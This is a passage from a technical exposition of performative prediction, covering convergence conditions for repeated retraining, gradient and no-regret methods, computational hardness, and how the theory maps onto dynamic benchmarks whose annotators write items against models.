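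The single-number forecast shows why the ratio has to be below 1. If b = 1, there is no stable forecast, and each round of retraining adds 1 to the previous one. If b = −1, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.

Retraining can still converge when the ratio exceeds 1, because sensitivity includes every movement of the data, even those that leave the best fit unchanged. If an outcome always averages 10 and its standard deviation is 100 times the forecast, ε is far above 1, yet retraining under squared loss reaches 10 in a single round. Retraining also converged for some sensitivities above the threshold in the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues.

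Part of the data may not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that if a share α of the data comes from a source that does not react, the contraction factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the case that diverged, b = −1.2, suppose that half the data now average 1 whatever the forecast. The overall average becomes 1 − 0.6θ, and retraining converges to 0.625. This suggests that keeping a fixed core of items in a benchmark can make repeated training on it converge when training on the reacting items alone would not, although the stable model will be different.

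The fixed core could drift for outside reasons, which would move the stable model. If the stable model moves by at most Δ per round, the paper's contraction result implies that the retrained model eventually stays within about Δ/(1 − q) of it. With Δ = 0.1 and q = 0.6, that distance is at most about 0.25.

### Gradient steps

Full retraining finds the exact best fit in every round. A cheaper procedure, repeated gradient descent, takes one step downhill on the current data and then deploys the result:

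$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}[\nabla\ell(z;\theta_k)],$$

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only for sensitivities below γ/(β + γ), even with very small steps. Full retraining tolerates anything below γ/β, which is twice as much when β = γ, and they left open whether the gap was real. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was not: with a suitable step size, and a stable model that does not lie on the edge of the range, gradient descent converges whenever ε < γ/β. At or above that value there are problems on which no choice of step sizes works.

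Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why gradient steps computed on the current model's data can still lead to the stable model. On the data that the stable model produces, the loss is lowest at the stable model itself. At a distance $d$ from that point, the slope of this loss is at least γd, and the slope computed on the current data differs from it by at most εβd. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the two slopes are at most 30 degrees apart, so a small enough step still moves the model closer to the stable one. The error in the slope also shrinks as the model gets closer.

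The drawback is the larger number of deployments. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the step size that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use is guaranteed to reduce the distance by 5% per step, compared with 50% for a round of full retraining. At these guaranteed rates, removing 99% of the initial distance takes 90 deployments instead of 7.

Small steps can also help beyond the threshold if the problem is overshooting. Suppose b = −1.2 and the forecaster moves only halfway to the best fit in each round. The forecasts are then 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, the last of which matches the stable value to three decimals. With b = 1.2, however, moving toward the best fit always moves the forecast away from the stable value, so a smaller step only slows the divergence.

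### How much data each round needs

So far every round has used the full distribution, whereas a real developer has a sample. Perdomo and colleagues first handled this by requiring each sample to be close to the true distribution in earth mover's distance. To get within δ of the stable model they need, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, about

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)^{m}$$

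examples per round, where $m$ is the number of dimensions of a data point. If εδ = 0.1, that is about 100 examples for two dimensions and ten billion for ten. The guarantee also halves the permitted sensitivity to γ/(2β). Once the model is within δ, sampling noise can push it around, but it is very unlikely to push it out again.

This requirement reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. It grows as ε shrinks, although a weaker reaction should make learning easier. Also, retraining only has to estimate which way to move the model, which is much easier than matching a whole distribution in many dimensions.

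Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by working with the gradient directly. They also assume a limit on how noisy the gradient from a single example can be. One example per deployment is then enough, and the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after $k$ deployments, as it does for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on fixed data. In the error bound, γ − εβ replaces the usual γ. When εβ/γ is 0.9, γ − εβ is only a tenth of the curvature γ. Because the bound divides by the square of this quantity, guaranteeing the same error takes about 100 times as many examples as it would if the data did not react to the model.

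### Deploy after every example, or wait?

Ordinary machine learning theory treats updating a model and deploying it as the same thing, but performative prediction separates them because only deployment changes the data. In what Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deployment, the developer updates and releases the model after every example. In lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates between releases, using about $k^a$ examples collected under release $k$ before making release $k+1$, for some chosen $a>0$. The number of examples per round grows with $k$, so each round comes closer to full retraining.

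For an expected squared distance of 0.0001 from the stable model, the growth rates they derive give roughly the following figures, leaving out all constants:

| Schedule | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, a = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, a = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, a = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Among the lazy schedules, longer waits appear to do better on both counts, but this comparison leaves out constants that matter and depend on the reaction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore ran simulations, using an outcome that averages 10 + εθ and a forecaster who starts at 10. Greedy deployment did better when the reaction was weak, since the data hardly moved between releases, while lazy deployment did better when the reaction was strong. With ε = 0.9, the stable forecast is 100, far from the starting point. Lazy deployment approaches it at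 a linear rate, while the greedy method's error bound shrinks only as 1/k. Short waits between releases gave faster progress early on, but long waits did better later.

A developer who trains against annotators will be lazy in this sense, because developers don't release a new model after every test question. The main expense is each round of annotation, so the number of deployments matters more than the number of examples.

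### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, since their loss is not convex in their parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the loss stays the same. A strongly convex function cannot have two separate lowest points.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by working with the prediction function $f$ instead of the parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights. This also makes the modeled reaction more believable, since a loan applicant or an annotator responds to a model's outputs and never sees its weights.

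Their sensitivity condition is

$$\chi^2\big(D(f'),D(f)\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|f-f'\|^2,$$

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on the original data. The χ² divergence on the left takes the squared difference between the two probability densities, divides it by the density under $f$, and adds this up over all possible data points. With γ now the curvature of the loss in the prediction, and $M$ the largest slope of the loss in the prediction, the contraction factor becomes

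$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}.$$

The average squared difference between two models' predictions can be smaller on data that have reacted to a model than on the original data, and the constant $C$ limits how much smaller.

The proof follows the same steps as before, but it needs the stricter χ² divergence. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which the sensitivity is finite in earth mover's distance but retraining never settles. In essence, the model has a single slope $a$, and the data react so that retraining gives a slope of $3.75/a$. Starting from 1.5, the slope alternates between 1.5 and 2.5, however small ε is.

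The χ² condition is restrictive because the divergence is finite only if both models can give rise to the same kinds of data. Under this condition, the reaction can change how common inputs are, but it cannot create new ones. An annotator who invents a type of question that no earlier model would have provoked violates the condition.

The condition does hold when people try again after a rejection. Suppose a social network's automatic filter rejects a post with probability $f(x)+\delta$, and the user replaces the rejected post with a fresh draw from the original posts. With a larger δ, more users try again whatever the model predicts, so the model has less influence on the data. Mofakhami and colleagues calculate a contraction factor of (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 if δ exceeds 0.5.

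That result assumes that averaging two available prediction functions always gives another available one, which does not hold for networks of a fixed size. For squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker version without this assumption. The factor doubles, so δ has to exceed about 0.67, and retraining is only guaranteed to get close to the stable predictions. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal ones. In their simulations, a small network trained on credit data converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, but the researchers had programmed the applicants to react in the way the theorem requires.

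### Can retraining converge any faster?

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, removed the constant $C$ from the neural-network rate by measuring differences between predictions on the data that results from deploying a model. They also proved that neither this rate nor the original (εβ/γ)^t can be improved without further assumptions, because in both settings plain retraining converges no faster than the bound on some problems.

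Plain retraining uses only the latest data, but Khorsandi and colleagues found that older data help. If each new model is fitted to an equal mixture of the last two datasets, the stable models remain the same, but the contraction factor falls by about 13%. When $C$ is close to 1, this guarantees that retraining converges if √ε M/γ is below 1.155, instead of below 1. Averaging over more than two rounds gave no better guarantee.

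In the single-number forecast, pooling helps because the older data dampen each swing. With b = −1.2, a forecaster who pools the last two rounds goes from 0 and 1 to 0.4, 0.16, 0.664 and 0.506, and eventually settles at 0.455. With b = 1.2, the forecasts don't swing, and they grow without limit even with pooling. A benchmark that keeps the previous round's items alongside the new ones also pools its data, so it could steady a developer who keeps overcorrecting, but it could not stop a feedback loop that pushes the model ever further in one direction.

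## What happens when the reaction is strong or abrupt?

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining covers only weak, gradual reactions, because it requires εβ/γ to be below 1. Many real reactions are abrupt. For example, a doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 50% will treat a patient at 51% but not one at 49%, and treatment changes the patient's prospects. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, which step in when a student's predicted value falls below a cutoff. Students' chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

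### A threshold with no stable model

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate such a jump with a forecaster who announces a single number θ, between 0 and 1, and incurs squared loss. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 if θ is higher.

No forecast is stable. If the outcomes are all 1, the best fit is a forecast of 1, which turns them all into 0. The best fit is then 0, which turns them back into 1. Retraining on the latest data therefore alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and every forecast is as wrong as it can be. The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a performative risk of 1/4. It isn't stable either, because it makes every outcome 1, and a forecast of 1 would have no loss on the same data.

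Smaller steps, which rescued the overshooting forecaster with b = −1.2, only narrow the swings here. A forecaster who moves halfway to the best fit each time ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. Fitting each forecast to all the outcomes so far works better. The best fit is then their average:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
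| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the forecast is exactly 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds, where t is the round number. The forecasts approach the optimum and the loss per round falls from 1 towards 1/4, although the outcomes keep alternating.

For the single-number forecasts, keeping all the data has much the same effect as pooling the last two rounds. The forecasts settle when b = −1.2 and grow without limit when b = 1.2, but the growth is now slow. The thousandth forecast is about 17, a value that retraining on only the latest data passes after nine rounds.

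The threshold example suggests that keeping a benchmark's old items may also help when annotators switch targets abruptly, though the papers don't prove this. Suppose that a developer can improve a model's arithmetic only by making its spelling somewhat worse, and that annotators write items to test whichever skill is weaker. If each round's items replace the previous ones, the developer trains the model on arithmetic, finds that the new items test spelling, trains it on spelling, and finds that they test arithmetic again. If the benchmark keeps its old items, the developer has to balance the two skills and may settle on a compromise.

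But a cumulative score would fluctuate less over time even if the annotators kept switching targets every round. After 50 rounds of equal size, the newest round makes up 2% of the items, so failing every item in it lowers the score by at most two percentage points. To see how the model performs on the latest items, the developer needs to score them separately.

### When a stable model exists but is hard to find

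Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists however strong the reaction is, as long as ε is finite (so the reaction has no jumps), the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a bounded range. With b = 1 there was no stable forecast because the range was unlimited. The proof doesn't include a practical way to find the stable model.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a performatively stable point is in general PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin that depends on the accuracy required. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. This problem is among the hardest in the class, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

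Let $a$ be the tolerated error, defined as the largest improvement, estimated from the slope of the loss, that any move within the allowed range could bring. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for problems with a ratio of at most 1 + a/0.0147. With a tolerance of 0.0015, problems can therefore already be hard at a ratio of about 1.1.

The proof disguises another hard problem as a reaction to a model. Take a function $T$ that maps the allowed parameters to themselves and whose fixed points are hard to find. Suppose that deploying θ makes the data equal to

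$$g(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda T(\theta),$$

and that the loss is half the squared distance between model and data. The best fit to the data is then $g(\theta)$ itself, so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of $T$. If $T$ stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the sensitivity is at most 1 + λ(K − 1), which a small λ brings as close to 1 as one likes. In exchange, the tolerance has to shrink. Retraining moves the model only a fraction λ of the way to $T(\theta)$, so a model can look almost stable while it is far from any fixed point of $T$.

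The problem remains hard even if the data respond linearly to the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, a developer who knew the reaction would only have to solve a set of linear equations. But if each of the $d$ parameters has a lower and an upper limit, it may end up at either limit or in between, which makes $3^d$ combinations.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on any conjecture about fast algorithms. If the only way to get information about the reaction is to submit a model and receive the retrained one, the number of submissions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A developer who pays for a round of annotation with every submission would reach this limit before running out of computing power.

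When the ratio is only slightly above 1, plain retraining can fail, but other fast algorithms can still solve the problem. One of them works as long as the ratio exceeds 1 by no more than about $a^4$, ignoring constants.

These results all concern worst cases. The hard reactions encode other hard problems, and there is no particular reason to expect spammers or annotators to react this way. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in the standard form of strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a favourable decision. They suspect it may be easier, but they show that finding even a local optimum in this setting, meaning a classifier that no single changed label would improve, is as hard as other local search problems that researchers believe are intractable.

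### Choosing at random among several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer randomize. For each prediction the developer draws a model θ from a mixture μ, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. Its gap is the amount by which it falls short of this:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}[\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}[\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')].$$

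In the threshold example, suppose the forecaster announces 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcome is then 1 or 0 equally often. The best single forecast for such data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, while the mixture's loss is 0.25505. The gap is about 0.005, and it shrinks toward zero as the two forecasts move closer together.

To find such mixtures in general, Farina and Perdomo use online learning, which studies learners who choose a model, see an example, update and repeat. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same examples:

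$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta).$$

A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero on every sequence of examples, even if an opponent picks each example after seeing the current model. In the threshold example, retraining on the latest data loses 1 per round where a constant forecast of 1/2 would lose 0.25, so its regret stays at 0.75 per round instead of shrinking. Retraining on all the data has a regret of 0.30 per round after six rounds and 0.003 after a thousand.

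By their main theorem, if a developer runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss, the mixture that weights all $T$ models equally is, in expectation, stable up to a gap of Regret$_T$/$T$. The theorem holds for any distribution map.

The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary fixed rival θ*. In round $t$ the developer deploys θ_t and then receives an example $z_t$ from $D(\theta_t)$. Let $A_t$ be the excess loss of θ_t over the rival on this example, and let $\bar A_t$ be the expected excess loss over $D(\theta_t)$. The gap depends on the $\bar A_t$, but regret bounds the $A_t$. Because the developer fixes θ_t before $z_t$ arrives, the difference $\bar A_t-A_t$ has mean zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale with expected value zero. So in expectation, the average of the $\bar A_t$ equals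 the average of the $A_t$, which is at most Regret$_T$/$T$. The proof never compares the data that different models bring about, so it holds even when the reaction jumps.

Known regret bounds then give the speed. If the loss has curvature at least γ and slope at most $M$, retraining on all the data yields a gap of at most

$$\frac{M^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log T+1}{T}.$$

For the threshold example, this comes to 0.008 after a thousand rounds, while the actual gap is 0.003. For losses that are convex but have no minimum curvature, gradient descent with shrinking steps gives a gap that falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. These losses include the straight-line loss on which full retraining jumped between −1 and 1 no matter how weak the reaction was.

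Much the same proof works when several developers share the data. Earlier guarantees for that setting required the squares of the developers' εβ/γ ratios to add up to less than 1. If each ratio is 0.5, that condition allows three developers but not four. Farina and Perdomo require only that every developer use a no-regret algorithm. They also cover stateful settings, where the data depend on the whole history of models. In these settings, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models because the distributions may never settle.

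### What a stable mixture leaves out

A stable mixture can have a high performative risk. The mixture in the threshold example is close to the optimum, but a single stable model is also a stable mixture, and in one of the earlier examples the only stable model was the worst one available.

The theorem also doesn't produce one stable model. Each forecast in the threshold mixture is far from stable on its own, since after an announcement of 0.50 the outcome is always 1. A developer who releases one model per round can still apply the theorem to the whole record. Over all rounds together, no fixed model would have done much better on the items than the sequence of models that provoked them. This can be true even if every new release fails on the items it provokes.

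Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, examine how far the guarantee extends. They first prove that nearly stable mixtures exist, using a game in which a developer picks a mixture and a critic picks a rival model. If the critic moves first, the developer can deploy the rival model, and the gap is zero. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not affect the value of the game when the loss is convex, so the developer can bring the gap as close to zero as desired even when moving first.

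A gap of exactly zero may be impossible, as in the threshold example, where every mixture has a positive gap. Any mixture other than a constant 1/2 has a loss above 1/4, while the best single forecast for its data has a loss of at most 1/4. A constant 1/2 produces only 1s, which a forecast of 1 predicts perfectly.

Convexity matters more. Suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when the forecast is far from the outcome, and the outcome always equals the forecast. Whatever mixture of forecasts the forecaster uses, either always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would have lowered the loss by at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the general guarantee does not carry over to large AI models.

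The same paper gives an algorithm that needs far fewer deployments. Each deployment reveals the average slope of the loss at the deployed model, which the algorithm uses to cut away part of the parameter space. It then computes the mixture's weights without further deployments. For $d$ parameters and a gap of $a$, it needs about $d\log(1/a)$ deployments, ignoring smaller factors. With 10 parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 70, whereas the general bound for gradient descent requires about a million. The advantage disappears for models with billions of parameters, because the number of deployments grows with $d$.

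When εβ/γ is at most 1 and the original theorem's smoothness and curvature assumptions hold, averaging the parameters in the mixture found by Farina and Perdomo's algorithm gives a single model that is nearly stable. When the ratio is above 1, Anagnostides and colleagues' result rules out a fast general method for finding such a model, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

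Another way to handle a strong reaction is to assume more about its form. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. If $h$ is the deployed predictor, the outcome for an input $x$ averages

$$\alpha f^*(x)+b\,h(x).$$

The function $f^*$ is the stable signal, α > 0 is its strength, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback, as in the single-number forecasts. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The signal might be the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently.

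The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions. If the outcome for some input averages $m$, the prediction $p$ that minimizes $(p-m)^2+\delta p^2$ is $m/(1+\delta)$. Hence

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point $\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-b}f^*$ by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point if |b| is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. Such penalties are usually used to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty damps the feedback loop between the model and its data.

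With b = −1.2 and a signal of 1, the unpenalized forecasts swung ever more widely. With a penalty of δ = 1, they run 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.38, 0.272 and settle at 0.3125, whereas the stable forecast of the original problem is 0.455. When the forecaster announces 0.3125, the outcome averages 0.625, twice the forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can remove the equilibria that made the problem worth solving. In the threshold example, a penalty of δ = 1 also stops the alternation, but the forecaster then announces 1/2 for an event that happens every time.

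What survives, according to Hardt, is the ranking rather than the numbers. Suppose that two videos have signals of 1 and 2, that b = 1.2 and δ = 1, and that the platform starts with a strong bias towards the worse video:

| Round | Worse video (signal 1) | Better video (signal 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
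| Limit | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The better video overtakes the other in the fifth round, and its prediction ends up twice the other's. The stable predictions of the unpenalized problem would be −5 and −10, which rank the better video lower. The original stable point reverses the ranking in this way whenever b > 1, while the penalized limit keeps the correct order.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that, for any positive $b$, the predictions then turn towards the signal unless they start pointing exactly away from it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(α + b). If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, this bound is 0.9, and cutting the tangent by 99% can take 44 rounds.

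Both arguments for the ranking assume that the feedback is equally strong for every input. Hardt shows that penalized retraining still converges when the feedback varies across inputs, as long as the penalty exceeds what the strongest feedback requires, but the limit becomes $\alpha f^*(x)/(1+\delta-b(x))$. With δ = 1, a video with signal 1 and feedback 1.5 ends at 2, while one with signal 2 and no feedback ends at 1, so the platform would rank the worse video first.

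Hardt also derives a way to estimate $b$ from two successive updates. Without that estimate, a developer has to guess δ, and may choose a penalty too small to stop the divergence or one so large that it needlessly shrinks every prediction towards zero.

### What would the signal be in a benchmark?

In a mathematics test, the signal would be the correct answer. No model can change what 17 × 23 equals, so the feedback on the answers is zero, and only the mix of questions changes if annotators choose them to exploit a model's mistakes. Under Hardt's assumptions, that change doesn't matter, because the best answer to each question stays the same however often the question appears. But the result requires that no question vanishes from the mix or enters it for the first time, which fails when annotators invent new kinds of questions. It also requires that the model can fit each question separately,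 which fails when the model can get better at arithmetic only by getting worse at spelling.

In a test based on human ratings, the signal might be the rating an answer would get from people who had never used the model. Feedback would come from raters who have grown used to a popular model's style and now rate it higher. This feedback would probably be stronger for essays than for factual questions, and if so, even the ranking of answers could be wrong.

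Some targets contain no signal of this kind. Whether a prompt gets past a safeguard depends on the safeguard, even though the prompt's harmfulness does not. Reference answers copied entirely from the model under test have α = 0 and b = 1. Unpenalized retraining on them leaves every model unchanged, good or bad, and penalized retraining converges to predicting zero for everything.

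## How well does the theory fit a real benchmark?

Suppose a benchmark's organizers ask annotators to find questions that a language model gets wrong, add those questions to the test, and invite developers to try again. To apply performative prediction here, we have to specify who the learner is, what counts as deployment, how the test depends on the model, and which loss the learner minimizes. Each of these has more than one reasonable answer for a benchmark, whereas the answers are fairly obvious for a bank with a credit model.

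### Translating the terms

The learner could be a single developer or the whole field. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* treats the whole field as the learner, so its model-building step represents the combined efforts of everyone who competes. This is convenient because each round then has one learner and one model. But no one in the field chooses that model the way a bank chooses its credit model, and a developer who wants to steer the test must account for rivals. It is therefore better to treat each developer as a learner, provided that the theory can handle several learners.

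In the theory, deploying a model means exposing it to the people who will change the data. On this benchmark those people are the annotators, so a model counts as deployed once they can query it, even if it is unreleased. A product with millions of users does not count if no annotator ever tests it.

The distribution map covers everything between that moment and the next test: what the annotators try, which attempts the reviewers accept, and which items the organizers keep. Since annotators see only a model's answers, the map may depend on much less than the full model. In *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024) assume that the next distribution depends only on a short summary of the model and the current data, such as the accuracy on each subgroup. Two models with the same summary would then lead to the same test, and a developer could try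 to learn from a few rounds how the test changes with the summary.

Demirel and colleagues focus on reactions that change the proportions of the classes but not the kinds of items within each class. In their simulated benchmarks, a small added network learned to predict the new proportions. They assume that the developer knows which summary matters and that the mechanism stays fixed. An annotator who discovers a new kind of trick question within a class would violate the assumption that the items in each class stay the same.

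Benchmarks usually count mistakes, but the convergence theorems need a loss with a slope and some curvature. Developers avoid this problem by training on a smoother loss, but the two losses can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 51% on all of 100 yes-or-no questions, and another gives it 99% on 95 questions and 1% on the other five. The first makes no mistakes and the second makes five, yet the second has the lower average log loss, 0.24 against 0.67. Retraining on log loss would therefore favor the second model, even though the leaderboard ranks it lower.

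With these choices, a model's performative risk is its error rate on the round produced in response to it, and DPR(φ, θ) is the error rate of model θ on the round produced in response to model φ. Repeated retraining fits a real benchmark less well, because a developer normally trains on a lot of data besides the benchmark's items.

### Tests that keep their old items

Under the distribution map D(θ), the same model always leads to the same test. A benchmark that accumulates items doesn't work like this, because what the test contains this year depends on which models annotators attacked last year. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map

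$$D_{t+1}=T(D_t,\theta),$$

where $D_t$ is the current test distribution and θ is the model that people now react to. Leaving the same model in place can change the test again and again. If the test eventually settles, it does so at a fixed-point distribution $D_\theta$, which satisfies $D_\theta=T(D_\theta,\theta)$.

An equilibrium is now a pair $(D_S,\theta_S)$. The distribution $D_S$ must be a fixed point for the model $\theta_S$, and $\theta_S$ must be the best fit to $D_S$. To prove that retraining reaches such a pair, Brown and colleagues limit the reaction to the old distribution as well as to the model:

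$$W_1\big(T(D,\theta),T(D',\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,W_1(D,D')+\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2.$$

Retraining then converges to a unique stable pair if

$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)<1.$$

When β = γ, this condition requires ε to be below 1/2, while the theory without memory allows any ε below 1. An example from the paper shows why the stricter condition is needed. Suppose each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current forecast. Under squared loss, retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, so each new outcome equals 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.4 the outcomes approach 5, and with ε = 0.6 they grow without limit.

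A more natural model of a benchmark is one that replaces a share δ of its items each round:

$$D_{t+1}=(1-\delta)D_t+\delta D(\theta).$$

Brown and colleagues give this as an example of a transition map, but their theorem does not cover it when δ is small. With δ = 0.1, the next test inherits 90% of the current one, so the single constant ε would have to be at least 0.9. Separate constants solve the problem. Let $a$ limit the reaction to the old test and $s$ the reaction to the model. The best fits to two tests differ by at most β/γ times the distance between the tests, so a round of retraining multiplies that distance by at most $a+s\beta/\gamma$. Here $a$ is 1 − δ and $s$ is δ times the sensitivity ε of D(θ), which gives

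$$1-\delta\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big).$$

This factor is below 1 exactly when εβ/γ is below 1, so replacing items gradually keeps the original convergence condition but slows convergence. With εβ/γ = 0.5 and 10% of the items replaced per round, removing 99% of the initial distance takes 90 rounds instead of 7.

If a benchmark never discards items, each new round makes up a smaller share of the test than the last. The transition rule therefore changes with the benchmark's age, so the state has to include the number of rounds as well as the items.

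Some annotators might react to an older model because they work from an outdated list of tricks. Brown and colleagues study this kind of lag in a population of $k$ groups, in which the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still converges if εβ/γ is below 1. The learner can also wait $k$ rounds before each retraining, so that every group has caught up with the current model. In their simulation with three groups of loan applicants, waiting often required fewer retrainings but always took more rounds overall.

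Memory also changes what a score means. Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest long-run loss, measured after the model has stayed in place long enough for the data to settle. If 10% of the test is replaced each round, 22 rounds pass before 90% of it reflects the current model. Few developers would keep a model in place that long, so the leaderboard would mostly show how a model does on items added in response to its predecessors.

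### One test, many developers

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) lets the data depend on the models of all players. One of its examples has the structure of a shared benchmark: several navigation apps forecast travel times, drivers respond to all the forecasts, and every app observes the same traffic.

With several developers, there are two equilibrium concepts. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each developer's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could lower its own loss by switching models while the others keep theirs, even after accounting for how the switch would change the data. With one developer, the first reduces to performative stability and the second to performative optimality.

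The coin example shows how they differ when developers share the influence equally. Suppose that the coin follows the average of $n$ forecasts, again with μ = ε = 0.2. The stable forecast is 0.25 for any $n$. In the Nash equilibrium every developer chooses

$$\theta=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon/n},$$

which is 0.333 for one developer, 0.286 for two, 0.256 for ten and 0.251 for fifty. As in the market that Hardt and colleagues describe, the incentive to steer shrinks as the number of developers grows.

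Retraining by all developers converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\Big)^2}<1,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the sensitivity of developer $i$'s data to the whole set of models. At first sight, a crowded benchmark seems bound to violate this condition. Whether it does depends on how influence adds up. If an outcome averages 1 + $b$ times the mean forecast, each $\varepsilon_i$ is |b|/√n, and for squared loss the condition is |b| < 1 however many developers there are. If it averages 1 + $b$ times the sum of the forecasts, the condition becomes n|b| < 1. A round with a fixed number of items resembles the first case, since an item that annotators write against one model takes the place of an item against another.

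Each developer needs only the shared items to retrain, not knowledge of its rivals' models. If all developers have the same loss and can build the same models, they arrive at the same best fit, so their entries would be identical at a stable equilibrium. Differences in budgets, training data and architecture prevent this on a real leaderboard.

Leaderboards also rank models, so a developer has reason to care about its rivals' losses. Suppose each developer minimizes its own loss minus the average of its rivals' losses. On a given test, a developer can't change its rivals' losses, so its best fit is the same as before and the stable equilibrium doesn't move. The Nash equilibrium can, because a developer now gains from steering annotators towards questions that raise its rivals' losses more than its own.

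The developers may also never reach an equilibrium. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study developers who predict the same outcome from several features, using weights that are positive and sum to 1. The outcome moves against the forecasts, with strength $\lambda_i$ for developer $i$. Each developer adjusts its weights a little in every round instead of retraining fully. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given strengths and under some technical conditions, the weights converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough, and that this point is also optimal in this setting.

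For a given learning rate and two features, however, the process becomes chaotic once the total influence $\sum_i\lambda_i$ passes a threshold. There are then uncountably many starting points from which any two sequences of models repeatedly come arbitrarily close and repeatedly separate again. In one simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7, the total influence is 14 and the learning rate is 0.05. Starting from 0.2, their update rule gives

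0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, …

Near the stable point, each round multiplies the deviation by −2.15. A learning rate of 0.01 would bring this factor to 0.37, so the weights would settle.

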